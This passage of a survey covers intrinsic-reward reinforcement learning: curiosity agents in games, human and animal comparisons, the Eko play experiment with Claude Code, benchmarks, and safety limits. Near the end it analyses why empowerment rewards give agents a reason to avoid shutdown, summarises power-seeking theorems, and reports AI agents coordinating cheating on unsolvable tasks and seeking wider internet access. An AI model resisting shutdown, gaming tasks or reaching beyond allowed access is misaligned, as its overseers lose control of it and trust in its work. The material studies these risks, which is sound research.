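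A curious agent outscored an agent acting at random in 75% of the Atari games when its representation came from an inverse model, and in 70% when it came from a frozen random network. Two equally good agents would each come out ahead in about half the games, so curiosity helped with scoring. In some games the curious agent's scores were close to those of agents trained on the score itself, but in others, such as *Atlantis* and *Ice Hockey*, it did worse than random play.

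In *Breakout*, an agent can score points without being rewarded for them. The player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock bricks out of a wall. Each hit leaves a more complicated pattern of bricks, which is harder to predict, so the agent earns more curiosity reward by hitting more of them. Running out of lives restores the full wall, which earns less reward because the agent has seen it many times and can predict it more easily. The agent therefore keeps the ball in play.

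In the usual version of *Pong*, the opponent follows a fixed program. To find out how much the agent's play depended on that opponent, Burda and colleagues let curious agents control both paddles. The score is meaningless when one system plays both sides, so they measured the length of each game. The rallies grew longer until they reached a limit of the game software. The background then began to change colour at random, the game stopped responding, and the policy broke down.

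In the juggling task, which had one paddle and two balls, the agent learned to intercept and strike a ball when it came near. The researchers counted bounces to track its progress. The simulated ant developed a movement that resembled walking. This result is harder to judge, because the ant could go in any direction but the only available measure was progress along a track.

In *Super Mario Bros.*, the agent that discovered 11 levels also found secret rooms and defeated bosses. The researchers also trained agents on the first level and then on another, with curiosity as the only reward on both. The earlier training helped on a second level that looked similar, whichever representation the agent used. On a level with night-time colours, it helped only agents that used the inverse model, and it helped them less than on the similar-looking level.

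### What the games contribute

Burda and colleagues suggest that curiosity works so well in games because people designed them. A good game leads the player through new scenes and challenges, so progress and novelty tend to go together. An environment not built to hold a player's interest may offer a curious agent much less guidance.

Ending an episode at death can also give an agent information about what the designers wanted. An agent that earns 1 for every step it stays alive, and nothing after death, gets a high score in *Breakout* without any curiosity. The survey therefore let the return continue past death, as in random network distillation. The agents still learned to avoid dying, but only because death sent them back to the start of the game, which was familiar and so earned them little curiosity reward.

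### Kinds of behaviour and their causes

Three comparisons help to show whether a reward caused a behaviour. A random policy chooses actions without regard to the state, so it shows how often the behaviour happens by chance. An untrained policy, which has the same network as the trained one but with its random initial weights, can be a stricter test because it may favour one action or repeat itself. If the designers chose which variables the reward depends on, they also need to run the agent with all the variables included.

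The behaviours in this literature fall roughly into five types.

The strongest example of balance or gait is the pendulums and gibbon that stood upright when trained on the intrinsic reward F-CIP, because other intrinsic rewards did much worse with the same bodies. Testing an untrained policy would show how much of a movement comes from the body's mechanics. The gibbon test should also start every episode with the gibbon hanging, not near the upright position. The curious ant's walk has less support because no measurement of it was reported.

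The most striking case of escape or navigation is a humanoid trained with C-TeC that jumped over a maze wall. None of the other rewards produced the jump in the same body and maze, which is stronger evidence that C-TeC's reward led to it than a comparison with random movement would be.

Ji and colleagues' ant kicked a ball only when they measured empowerment over the ball's position alone, so the kicking depended on the choice of variables as well as the reward. The juggling agent is a better example of a general reward leading an agent to handle objects, because it worked from the whole image, though the image contained little besides the balls and the paddle that could earn it reward.

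The best example of crafting and survival is Ji and colleagues' empowerment agent in Craftax-Classic. Its complex crafting is better evidence than its survival, because a reward for staying alive also produced survival. Here too, the researchers had chosen the variables, in this case the inventory. Repeating the test with the whole state would show how much that choice contributed.

Idle or degenerate behaviours include holding a static pose as a learned skill, never leaving a quiet place when rewarded for minimising surprise, and watching television when rewarded for curiosity. Researchers can often predict such behaviour from the reward formula. An agent may also stand still because training failed, so researchers should check whether moving would have earned it more reward. If not, the reward explains why it stands still.

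Some of the most athletic behaviour came from the agents that used ramps in XLand and the very deep networks that propelled a humanoid over a wall. It does not belong in this list because their goals were supplied from outside.

### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

People can play the same games as agents without being told what to achieve. Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, recorded 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12 playing Crafter for up to 20 minutes. None had seen the game before. The researchers explained the controls but gave no objective and showed no score. Adults took more than 2,700 actions on average and children more than 1,300.

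The researchers compared people with four kinds of agent, running each kind 13 times. The first used APT, which rewards an agent for reaching varied states. The second used NovelD, which gives a large reward for crossing from familiar to unfamiliar states, with familiarity measured by random network distillation. The third earned a task reward for unlocking achievements, and the fourth acted at random. The first three trained for a million steps. The agents received labels for the objects around them instead of pixels, because people can recognise objects such as trees at once.

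Five scores measured how many achievements each player reached overall, how many they reached per episode, how broadly and how deeply they progressed through the chain of achievements, and how much of the map they visited. Random agents did worst on almost all of them, so the intrinsic rewards helped. NovelD did better than APT on every score except breadth. It did about as well as the children, except that it covered less of the map. Adults did better than both intrinsically rewarded agents on all five scores.

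Agents given the task reward reached as many achievements per episode as the adults and more than the children. The learning algorithm could therefore reach many of the achievements within a million steps if rewarded for them. This suggests that better intrinsic rewards could close part of the gap between intrinsically rewarded agents and the adults.

But people also brought prior knowledge to the game. Someone who knows what a pickaxe is for can guess that it will work on a rock. Most of the children and about half of the adults had played a similar game, *Minecraft*, although the researchers found that this made little difference. An earlier version of the work, *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration* (Lidayan, Du and colleagues, 2025), reported that agents needed over 100 times as many interactions as people to reach similar performance. That gap reflects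 differences in prior knowledge and speed of learning as well as in motivation.

The researchers also calculated entropy, information gain and empowerment from each player's actions. Adults who achieved more scored higher on all three. Among children, progress was linked to entropy and empowerment but not to information gain, perhaps because children tried many actions that had no effect.

These links follow partly from how the researchers defined states and total empowerment. They described a state by what the player was facing, what was in the inventory and any improvement in health, food, water or energy, ignoring movement. Most achievements change one of these things, so a player who collects coal or makes a pickaxe reaches new states and raises the entropy. Total empowerment is a sum over all the states a player has experienced, so it also tends to rise with the number of states.

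APT agents had lower entropy than the other trained agents, although their reward was meant to increase it. One reason is that the reward depended on everything in view, including the position of every tree, so the agents could earn it from differences that the researchers' entropy measure ignored.

Entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising steadily. Lidayan and colleagues suggest that a reward for variety might work best early in exploration and a reward for control later. This idea remains untested, because they did not train an agent on empowerment, which would have taken too much computation.

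In the recordings, 21% of the remarks that children made to themselves stated a goal, such as "I need meat!", compared with 10% for adults. Children who stated goals more often also reached more achievements per episode, with a correlation of 0.80. But this analysis included only ten children, and those who were more interested in the game may simply have talked more about what they wanted to do.

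### A zebrafish that stops trying

Researchers can compare an agent's behaviour with an animal's, and its network with the animal's brain. Keller, Tornell and colleagues (2025), in *Autonomous Behavior and Whole-Brain Dynamics Emerge in Embodied Zebrafish Agents*, studied how young zebrafish respond when swimming has no effect. In a virtual arena, a fish switches from active swimming to passivity when its efforts do not move the scene around it. Earlier experiments had traced this switch to astrocytes, non-neuronal brain cells that gradually accumulate signals of failure and then trigger other cells that suppress swimming.

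The simulated fish has six linked segments and sees about as sharply as a real zebrafish. In the test, its head is fixed and moving stripes make it seem to drift backwards, whatever it does. The usual curiosity rewards give it no lasting reason to switch between swimming and resting. Rewarding prediction error can fix its attention on noise, while rewards based on model disagreement or learning progress fade once the models have learned what each behaviour does.

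The new method, 3M-Progress, uses two world models. One learns in an environment where the fish can swim freely, and the researchers then freeze it. The other continues to learn in the new situation. The mismatch between them is

ε = *D*(*p*ₒₗ𝒹‖*p*ₙₑ𝓌),

where *D* is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between their predictions of what will happen next. Here it is proportional to the squared distance between the two predictions. If the fish tries to swim with its head fixed, the old model expects the scene to respond and the new one does not, so the mismatch is large. The reward depends on how the current mismatch compares with its recent history, which favours changes of behaviour over carrying on in the same way.

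Keller and colleagues report that this was the only reward they tried that produced stable switching like that of real fish. The agent's internal activity also accounted for nearly all the explainable variation in the activity of the recorded neurons and astrocytes.

However, the researchers designed the reward with this behaviour in mind. They wanted an agent that would consistently give up on things it could not control, as zebrafish had done in earlier experiments. The result shows that such a reward can produce the behaviour, but reproducing a behaviour that had not guided the design would be a stronger test of whether fish have a similar drive.

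### Twenty rewards in one fruit fly

Kutscher and colleagues instead took 20 existing rewards and trained an agent on each for 50 million decisions, using the same simulated fruit fly and basic network design. Every tenth of a second, the agent chose one of seven movements: go forward, turn gently or hard to either side, stop or groom. A fixed controller carried out the movement using leg motions recorded from real flies. The agents could not invent a gait, so the study covers only how they chose among ready-made movements.

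The agents trained among obstacles and sources of odour. The researchers then froze each policy and tested it with the fly's head fixed and its legs on a ball, without light or smells. This copied an earlier experiment in which activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a real fly would turn left or right, 8 to 15 seconds before the turn. They tried to make the same prediction from the agents' networks, and also from movement alone during the same period. Guessing would be right 50% of the time:

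| | Predicted from brain or network activity | Predicted from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Real flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| Never Give Up | 65.4% | 66.3% |

Never Give Up came closest to matching the flies in how accurately internal activity predicted turns. Kutscher and colleagues still considered DIAYN the best match, partly because internal activity predicted turns about 1.1 times as well as movement did in both DIAYN and the flies. DIAYN also came closest to reproducing the differences between individual flies, some of which turned mostly left and others mostly right. Nine DIAYN runs, each with its own skill code, covered more of this range than any other method did.

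An untrained DIAYN network with the same schedule of codes varied much less than the trained one, so the range came from training and not from the codes. APT and some untrained policies had an average turning bias close to that of the flies, so matching this average is not good evidence for a reward. Nine of the 20 methods failed a more basic test because they produced no turns or turned in only one direction.

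DIAYN may be accurate because the policy keeps the same code for the whole half-hour, so a code that favours left turns helps predict a left turn at any time. Kutscher and colleagues likewise suggest that the activity reflects a lasting strategy rather than preparation for a particular turn. They propose that each fly has a fairly fixed way of exploring, and that variety across the population helps the species survive. Their simulation shows that a skill reward can produce this kind of variety, but it does not test how it evolved.

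### Eko

A language model can also be active in an unfamiliar environment without receiving any reward. In *Is this machine playing?*, Cloos, Norelli and colleagues (2026) put a coding assistant, Claude Code running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, in control of a body on a simulated island. The agent, called Eko, had no task. Eko's network does not change during the experiment, so the study shows what an already trained model does and what it can learn by writing notes. It does not test an intrinsic reward.

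Eko receives a text description of every object and has six commands: move, jump, stop, pick up, place and throw. The island has twelve cubes, a rock, a ring and several raised platforms, the tallest of which is the Spire. If the rock hits something hard enough, new cubes appear. Every hour, the program restores the island and clears the model's working context but keeps Eko's files of notes. The main experiment ran 13 separate agents for 30 hours each.

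The agents built towers, laid out pictures on the ground, climbed platforms and invented simple versions of basketball and bowling. Eight of them reached the top of the Spire. Another spent most of its time drawing with cubes and never got onto a raised platform, because its notes contained the false claim that jumping was useless for climbing.

Cloos and colleagues then gave each agent an hour to pursue one of four goals in a fresh copy of the island. They compared the 13 experienced agents with 13 that had only blank notes:

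| Goal | After 30 hours | No experience |
|---|---|---|
| Build more than two five-block towers | 8 of 13 agents | 2 of 13 agents |
| Put objects on the Spire | 10.3 objects on average | 3.5 objects on average |
| Throw a block onto the Spire without climbing | 10 of 13 succeeded | Fewer than half succeeded |
| Build the tallest tower | Similar heights | Similar heights |

The twelve cubes are enough for only two five-block towers, so building more requires the trick with the rock. When the researchers deleted every mention of the trick from one agent's notes, its average fell from six towers to two, while its other scores stayed the same. Another agent had wrongly written that placing blocks was an unreliable way to stack them and that throwing was better. It built taller towers once the researchers deleted this from its notes.

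Six agents discovered that they could throw a block higher by throwing it during a jump, which the researchers did not know was possible. The block gains the speed of the jump, so it can reach the top of the Spire, which is 20 units high and out of reach of even the fastest throw straight up from the ground. In one agent's tests, a gentle throw reached 8.8 units from the ground and 25.6 during a jump. The agent reasoned that throwing while falling should have the opposite effect, and that throw reached only 8.1. A different agent took one minute to land a block on the Spire with the trick in its notes, and 19 minutes after the trick was deleted from them.

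The trick was new to the researchers, but it came from a rule about speed already in the island's code. Codex, another AI coding assistant, had added the rule when it wrote the code, although the researchers' description had not asked for it. The agents' other explanations were sometimes wrong. One agent concluded that the ring flew further because of its aerodynamic shape, but the program does not simulate aerodynamics.

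The four tests show that 30 hours of experience helped, and the deleted notes show how some of what the agents learned carried over. They do not show that the agents learned better through play than they would have in another way. A comparison with agents that spent the same 30 hours on assigned tasks would address this.

### Was Eko playing?

Cloos and colleagues look for four signs of play: making one's own rules, returning to an activity with variations, make-believe, and pursuing goals for their own sake while staying ready to change them. They draw these signs from writers such as the historian Johan Huizinga and the biologist Gordon Burghardt.

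In the transcripts, one agent placed eight cubes around a monument and hopped from one to the next without touching the ground. The agent that liked to draw made a different figure in each of 25 consecutive sessions. Another arranged the cubes as a clock face and acted as the hour hand. The same agent later recorded 50 cycles of juggling, then noticed that they had taken 2.4 seconds, less time than a single proper throw and catch. It cancelled the record and tried again under stricter rules.

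It is harder to establish that the activity was voluntary. A file in the agents' workspace described them as naturally curious, easily bored and fond of exploring. Whenever the model stopped, it received an automatic message not to stop and to continue doing whatever it wanted. The agents were reset hourly because they otherwise became less active after a few hours and often fell into idle loops. Even with the resets, some agents answered a series of the automatic messages with a single full stop.

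The description of a curious character was probably not the main cause. The researchers ran five more agents without it and with much shorter instructions, and saw no clear difference in the range of activities. But these agents still received the automatic messages and the templates for their notes. One template was for recording techniques and hypotheses, and what would confirm or refute them, which may well have encouraged experiments.

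The choice of model mattered more. Agents running on GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 did far less, even with the full instructions. Only one of the five GPT-5.5 agents recorded building a tower, and none of the five Kimi agents recorded making a pattern on the ground.

To compare models from the same company, the researchers asked Claude Opus 5 to identify and rate episodes of play without seeing the models' names. Over the first ten hours, Opus 4.7 scored about five times as high as the smaller Haiku 4.5 on each sign of play. The total is the sum of all episode scores, so an agent that does more can score higher even if each activity is no more playful. Opus 5 counted only actions with visible results on the island, so an agent could not score by describing a game. But Opus 5 could use the agent's words to interpret those actions, and without the words a ring of cubes might not be recognisable as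 a clock.

Those words, and many of the activities, clearly come from the human writing that language models learn from, which describes bowling, constellations and Christmas trees, as well as how curious people behave when they have nothing to do. Cloos and colleagues argue that the agents were not just replaying memorised examples, because they learned facts about an unfamiliar world and used them later. This argument is convincing for the rock and the throwing trick, but less so for make-believe and invented rules, which a model could adapt from human accounts of play without any drive of its own.

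A model may also act as it thinks an experiment requires. In early runs, before the researchers isolated the agents from other files, some agents worked out that they were in an experiment and wrote about what it might be testing. Isolating the agents removed those clues, but the models had still learned what experiments and games are like.

Eko's behaviour therefore fits the outward signs of play, but the transcripts cannot show why it occurred, and the researchers leave open whether the agent enjoyed anything. An agent trained from scratch on an intrinsic reward could not have learned the behaviour from human text, but its make-believe would be harder to recognise because it could not explain that a cube was meant to be a bowling pin.

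## How results are measured and which rewards do best

An agent with no task has no natural score, so researchers have to choose one. They mainly use five measures, and a reward that does well on one can do badly on another.

### Five measures

State coverage is the number of different states an agent visits, usually counted in squares or bins. It can be measured without a task, but the result depends on which variables the researchers count. In the ten-cell world, an agent that walks from end to end without pressing covers all ten cells but only half of the 20 combinations of cell and lamp. Coverage also doesn't measure whether the agent learned anything from its visits. Laskin and colleagues left it out of their benchmark because they found it hard to define a general measure of how varied an agent's data are.

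Researchers can also record an agent's task score without using it as a reward, as Burda and colleagues did with 48 Atari games. A high score means that the intrinsic reward leads to behaviour the game's designers wanted. A low score is harder to interpret, because an agent that stays at the lamp scores 0 on the task of reaching cell 9 even if its world model contains everything the agent needs to get there.

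Researchers often report an agent's zero-shot return on a task as a percentage of the score of an agent trained on that task from the start. A poor result may come from the world model or from the method that turns it into a policy.

Few-shot gain compares a pretrained agent with one that starts from scratch, after equal practice on the task. In Craftax-Classic, an agent that Keller and colleagues pretrained with Never Give Up scored 15.8 after 500,000 steps of practice, while an agent without pretraining scored 5.9. The gain is

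(15.8 − 5.9)/5.9 = 168%.

Dividing a gain by a low starting score makes it look large, so Keller and colleagues also divide the gain by the score of a fully trained agent. If that score were 20, a gain of about 10 points would be about 50%.

Practice saved measures how much longer an agent would need to train without pretraining. The agent that started from scratch took about 3.11 million steps to reach 15.8, or 6.2 times as many as the pretrained one. This ratio excludes the five million steps of pretraining, which bring the pretrained agent's total for a single task to 5.5 million, far more than 3.11 million. If a second task brought the same saving, the totals would be 6 million steps with pretraining and 6.22 million without, so pretraining would slightly reduce the total.

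### The Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark

By 2021, papers on intrinsic rewards used different learning algorithms, tasks and test procedures, so a higher score did not necessarily mean a better reward. Laskin and colleagues created the URLB benchmark to remove these differences. They tested eight rewards, each with the same learning algorithm and ten random seeds. After pretraining, each agent had 100,000 steps to learn one of twelve tasks. A two-legged walker and a four-legged robot each had four movement tasks, and a robot arm had four places to reach. A score of 100% meant matching an agent that had trained on the task for two million steps.

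The best methods reached only 40% to 70%. When agents received joint readings, 100,000 steps of practice from random weights worked about as well as most kinds of pretraining. Most methods lost 20% to 50% of their performance when they had to learn from images instead. APT and Proto-RL did best with joint readings and the Intrinsic Curiosity Module did best with images, while skill rewards did worse. In 9 of 18 comparisons, longer pretraining brought no improvement or made the results worse, which Laskin and colleagues considered potentially the biggest drawback of the methods.

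A year later, Rajeswar, Mazzaglia and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning Benchmark from Pixels*, came close to solving the image version:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| No pretraining, no world model | 17.7% |
| Disagreement reward, no world model | 39.0% |
| World model, no pretraining | 28.2% |
| World model pretrained with Plan2Explore | 76.6% |
| The same, reusing only selected parts | 83.1% |
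| The same, with a planner added | 88.9% |
| The same, with a different curiosity reward | 93.6% |

Most of the improvement came from combining pretraining with a world model, while changing the intrinsic reward added less than five points to the final score. Without a world model, everything the agent keeps from pretraining depends on the intrinsic reward, which disappears when the task begins. A world model describes how the body moves, which is the same in the new task. Rajeswar and colleagues always kept the world model and discarded the old value function. They kept the exploration policy for the walking robots but not for the arm, where a habit of moving far away could make the agent miss its target.

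### Twenty-four rewards on one base

In November 2026, Keller and colleagues published a comparison of nine curiosity rewards, four entropy rewards and eleven competency rewards, all built into DreamerV3. They tested zero-shot control on all 25 tasks in the DeepMind Control suite, using joint readings and a world model that reconstructs its observations. For Craftax-Classic and the walker, they also tried the two world models that learn without reconstruction. As a baseline, they used an agent that acted at random during pretraining.

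On the 25 control tasks, many rewards gave zero-shot returns of about 100% of a task-trained agent's score. Disagreement, CIG and Never Give Up were among the best. These figures are interquartile means, which leave out the highest and lowest quarters of the results, so an agent could fail completely on six of the 25 tasks and still average 100%.

In Craftax, the best combination reached 51%. Plain prediction error did particularly well, while many entropy and competency rewards did no better than random actions. Keller and colleagues suggest that the game is harder because its achievements build on one another and the agent has to remember more. They do not think images fully explain the drop, because curiosity also worked well for the walker with images.

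Results were also uneven in a simulated kitchen. Random network distillation led to 100% success on a microwave task, but no reward led to success with a hinged cabinet. Only Proto-RL ever succeeded with the bottom burner, in 20% of attempts.

Keller and colleagues conclude that curiosity was the strongest family of rewards overall. They ranked all 24 rewards in six settings, converted the ranks to a scale from 0 to 100, and averaged the scores of the four best rewards in each family, using whichever world model suited that family best. Curiosity scored 83, entropy 65 and competency 53.

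This procedure favours larger families. It dropped the five weakest curiosity rewards but kept all the entropy rewards, because there were only four. Keller and colleagues also count Never Give Up as curiosity, although part of its reward depends on how often the agent has visited similar states. The low score for competency is more convincing, because that family had the most rewards to choose from.

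The ranking of individual rewards looks different. Keller and colleagues averaged the few-shot gain over nine settings: the walker with joint readings, the walker with images, and Craftax, each with three world models. Gains here are percentages of a task-trained agent's score. These are ten of the rewards:

| Reward | Family | Average gain |
|---|---|---|
| Proto-RL | Entropy | +25.8% |
| Never Give Up | Curiosity | +23.8% |
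| Random network distillation | Curiosity | +20.1% |
| Disagreement | Curiosity | +19.8% |
| MAX, another ensemble method | Curiosity | +18.0% |
| Plain prediction error | Curiosity | +17.7% |
| Intrinsic Curiosity Module | Curiosity | +12.8% |
| CIG | Curiosity | +10.7% |
| C-TeC | Curiosity | +0.8% |
| APT | Entropy | −1.7% |

One entropy reward ranked first and another ranked last. More elaborate curiosity rewards often did worse than simple ones, perhaps because the world model already supplied a good representation. Never Give Up was an exception. It adds a memory of the current episode to random network distillation, which raised the score by 3.7 points on average.

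Keller and colleagues also varied how long a policy trained inside the frozen world model before training on the task in the real environment. For the walker with image inputs, longer training in the model improved both the zero-shot score and the score after real training. In Craftax, going from 5,000 to 50,000 updates in the model raised the zero-shot score but lowered the score after real training. At 500,000 updates, the zero-shot score stopped improving and the score after real training fell much further. Keller and colleagues suggest that the model predicted familiar situations well but predicted the steps needed for further progress poorly, so a policy that trained in it too long became committed to the situations the model already predicted well.

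### Why C-TeC did well on one measure and badly on another

C-TeC, which rewards unpredictable futures, beat three older rewards on coverage in its main robot tests. In Keller and colleagues' comparison, C-TeC's average gain was close to zero, far below that of plain prediction error. These results are compatible because the robot tests counted the places that a body or a cube reached, while Keller and colleagues measured how much the stored experience and world model helped a new policy. An agent can cross a maze without collecting much data that would help a walker learn to run.

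The reward also changed between the tests. Mohamed and colleagues normally let C-TeC look about 100 steps ahead in the robot tests. Keller and colleagues could use only the 15 steps of an imagined sequence, and they pretrained for at most five million steps, a hundredth of the length of the main robot tests. C-TeC's coverage depends heavily on the length of training. After 30 million steps, the ant had reached 1,119 positions, compared with about 2,500 after longer training, and the robot arm had moved the cube to about 31,000 positions, compared with 135,000. A fairer test would measure both coverage and few-shot gain for the same trained agents.

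### Tuning, seeds and selected examples

Designers may use task scores to choose the settings of an agent that trains without a task reward. Laskin and colleagues tried a grid of settings for each reward and kept those that performed best. Mohamed and colleagues compared several distance formulas for C-TeC and used one for the robots and another for Craftax. Someone with a new environment and no task would not know which settings or formula to choose. *Unsupervised Learning of Efficient Exploration* (2026) reduces this problem for its own method by choosing settings on training tasks, without looking at the results of later fine-tuning.

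Choosing the best of many candidates also exaggerates its score, because the winner is often partly lucky. In *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut*, Metoyer (2026) ran two searches for bonuses that would help an agent learn two MiniGrid tasks when added to the task reward. One search concentrated on promising candidates and the other drew them at random. Each tested 120 candidates, with three runs per task. The first search's best candidate scored 0.707 and the random search's best scored 0.610, where 1 would mean success throughout training. In ten new runs per task, the first fell to 0.587 and the second rose to 0.632, reversing their order.

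Metoyer guarded against such errors by publishing the test plan before the search began and keeping a third task out of the search. On that task, the reward chosen by the first search beat a novelty bonus, the reward from the random search and the task reward on its own. But the agent trained with it solved the task in only 4 of 20 runs. With a reward that an earlier study had designed by hand around events specific to the task, picking up the key and opening the locked door, the agent solved it in all 20.

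Hand-chosen variables can also make an exploration reward look more general than it is. Mohamed and colleagues tested C-TeC with the full state and with only the position of the body or the cube, which the coverage score also used. C-TeC led in both cases, but its lead with the full state is better evidence that the reward is general.

Results from a few runs can be misleading even when nobody selects among them. *RLDISCOVER* (2026), which uses a language model to develop learning algorithms, includes an example in which a car must climb a hill. A run either succeeds, with a score of about −130, or fails, with −200. The same algorithm averaged −178.6 over three runs and −144.9 over ten. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), five runs per game are too few for a standard set of Atari tests, because more than half the time a change with no real benefit would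 appear to help.

Rajeswar and colleagues used at least three seeds per experiment. Keller and colleagues show error bars across seeds but do not say how many they used. When ten rewards score close together, the number of seeds can affect how they rank.

Videos need similar care. Screenshots of the C-TeC humanoid show that it jumped over the wall, but not how often. Researchers could report the share of episodes that contain a jump or, before watching any episodes, randomly choose which to show.

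### Learning from experience or from people

All these measures cover particular bodies, games and simulated rooms. Researchers disagree about whether learning from experience could eventually produce an agent that handles most tasks a person might name, or whether such an agent should begin by imitating people.

David Silver and Richard Sutton argued in a 2025 essay, *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, that learning from human data cannot take agents far beyond what people already know. They proposed that agents instead learn mainly by acting over long periods, with rewards based on measurable results in the world. Constantin (2026), in *Richard Sutton leaves Carmack to start his own AI lab*, reports that Sutton believes intelligence comes from experience at run time, not from a human-curated dataset. His company, Oak Lab, aims to build an agent that keeps learning in real time on about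 20 watts.

Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, aims to reach superintelligence through reinforcement learning. *Ineffable Intelligence adds 6 "cofounders," hiring from Google DeepMind and InstaDeep* (Kahn, 2026) reports that the company raised $1.1 billion at a valuation of $5 billion. These figures reflect investors' expectations rather than the method's capabilities. The argument for learning from experience is also broader than the argument for intrinsic rewards, because agents can learn from task rewards based on measurable results, such as exam marks.

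Vedder, in *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda*, expects robots to follow the path of language models. They would first imitate large amounts of human behaviour, then improve through reinforcement learning in simulation. He argues that imitation gave language models broad knowledge but also taught them to guess confidently, and that practice with scored outcomes made them more reliable. His evidence from robotics is that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, trained partly on first-person human video and recordings of people operating robots, can control robots on basic tasks without further training.

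Vedder acknowledges that robotics has no store of data comparable to the internet. He also thinks people cannot keep correcting a robot by hand for every new task, so reinforcement learning has to take over. He proposes recreating real situations in a conventional simulator, training there and returning the result to the robot. He has "a high degree of confidence" in this approach, but its success is still a forecast.

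Simulated practice does not always transfer to the real world. Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, describes a robot from the company Figure that learned to walk in simulation and then walked in reality without changes, but he adds that the strategy works less well for many other tasks. Poor transfer is a problem both for Vedder's second stage and for agents that explore a simulator with an intrinsic reward.

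The two sides agree that agents need reinforcement learning but disagree about where the initial broad knowledge should come from. Existing results partly support each side. The humanoid models Meta Motivo and BFM-Zero relied on recordings of human movement. The XLand agents learned to handle new games without demonstrations, but only within one kind of simulated world. A direct test would give an imitation-trained agent and an experience-trained agent the same budget for data, computing and real practice, and then have an independent group choose the tasks.

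## Unwanted behaviour and ways to constrain it

A task-independent reward does not specify which outcomes are harmful. Breaking an object can be surprising, create a new state and show control over the world, so such a reward may favour it. This problem differs from padding an answer to raise a confidence score or fooling a faulty judge of success, because the reward may be measuring exactly what its designers intended.

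### How the rewards treat a breakable object

This version of the ten-cell world has no lamp or television, but it has a vase in cell 2. If the agent presses there, the vase breaks and stays broken for the rest of the episode.

An agent rewarded for prediction error receives a reward of 0.25 for its first press, as it did at the lamp. It breaks several vases before its model has learned what pressing does and the reward fades.

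Rewarding an agent for state entropy gives it a lasting reason to break a vase. If the agent can occupy ten cells and the vase can be intact or broken, there are 20 possible states instead of 10, which raises the maximum entropy from 3.32 to 4.32 bits. To reach that maximum, the agent must spend half its time with the vase broken.

Rewarding empowerment encourages the agent to keep the vase intact. From cell 2, two steps can lead to eight outcomes while the vase is whole (3 bits) but only five once it is broken (2.32 bits). The agent would stay near the vase and keep the option of breaking it. It would also have a reason to avoid shutdown, because an agent that is switched off can bring about only one outcome and so has no empowerment.

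Researchers have observed some physical versions of these problems. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024) found in *Do's and Don'ts* that a simulated four-legged robot trained with METRA moved mainly by rolling. In tests by Berseth and colleagues, simulated humanoids trained with curiosity rewards jumped off a cliff. Such falls are harmless in a simulator but can damage a physical robot. The concern that agents might resist shutdown rests on argument rather than observation, because none of these agents shared its environment with a person who could switch it off.

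### Empowerment and power

Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, warn that training an assistant to empower itself would create "a general power-seeking agent". The main formal work on power-seeking comes from Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*. They define the power of a state as the agent's average ability to earn reward from there, over a range of possible reward functions:

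power(*s*) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × average of [*V**(*s*) − *R*(*s*)].

*V**(*s*) is the best possible return from state *s* under reward function *R*. Subtracting *R*(*s*) removes the reward for the starting state, which the agent cannot influence, and the factor in front keeps the result finite as γ approaches 1.

Suppose an agent maximises its long-run average reward and can either enter a permanent shutdown state or stay forever in one of three rooms. Four different reward values can be assigned to these four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the highest value in 6 of them, so avoiding shutdown is optimal in the other 18. If the rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, power is 0.5 in the shutdown state and approaches 0.8 while the agent can still reach all four outcomes.

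Turner and colleagues prove a general version of this. If one set of long-run outcomes contains a copy of another, the larger set is optimal for at least as many rearrangements of any reward function as the smaller one. They conclude that agents maximising average reward would generally prevent people from deactivating them, if they physically could. The same reasoning suggests that optimal agents tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it removes options.

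The proofs assume a finite number of states, an agent that observes the whole state, and an optimal policy. *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) extends some of the results to nearly optimal policies. The proofs also give every rearrangement equal weight, although designers choose rewards deliberately. They assume that the reward depends only on the state, whereas a curiosity reward changes as the agent learns.

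In these theorems, power is a means of earning some other reward. An empowerment reward makes something similar to power the aim, so the concern applies without counting how many reward functions favour power. But empowerment is not identical to power as the theorems define it, and Turner and colleagues describe cases where empowerment gives less intuitive answers than their measure.

Existing experiments on empowerment are weak evidence about capable agents. Mohamed and Rezende's agents looked five steps ahead in small simulated rooms, and building a wall against lava is very different from taking control of something people need. However, an agent with a short empowerment horizon can still plan far ahead. The horizon limits which effects count towards each state's empowerment, while the discount factor determines how far ahead the policy plans. With a discount factor of 0.99, an agent that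 receives 1.58 bits per step has a return of 158 bits, and it loses most of that if a shutdown is near. It therefore has a reason to avoid shutdown even with a horizon of one step. Whether it could avoid shutdown depends on its abilities and on what it knows about the off switch.

More capable agents have sought general-purpose resources while working on tasks. In OpenAI tests that METR and Redwood Research investigated in August 2026, more than 1,200 AI agents had tasks with no legitimate solution. They coordinated their cheating, and some worked to get better internet access because it might be useful to the group. This supports the argument that power is useful as a means to other goals, but these agents were not pursuing an empowerment reward.

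### Safety limits during exploration

One way to constrain an agent is to block dangerous actions regardless of their reward. A safety critic is a network that estimates how likely an action is to lead to later failure. In *Learning to be Safe* (2020), the agent trains a critic during pretraining, then uses it to restrict its actions while learning a new task. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) pretrains a safety policy as well as a critic, and uses the critic to determine when the safety policy should take over from the exploration policy.

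*Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (2020) trains a critic to overestimate the risk of an action, so that its errors are more likely to block a safe action than to allow a dangerous one. This reduces exploration. If the limit is 10% and the critic estimates a 15% risk for an action whose true risk is 5%, the agent never takes that action or learns what it leads to.

URSA, the system that learned skills on a physical four-legged robot, applies a limit to each skill. *From Tabula Rasa to Emergent Abilities* defines the expected safety cost of skill *z* as

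*C*(*s*, *z*) = average of Σ γⁱ *c*ₜ₊ᵢ,

where *c* is the cost at each step, and requires *C* to be at most 0. If costs are never negative, this excludes every skill that sometimes ends in a costly fall, even if the skill would be useful.

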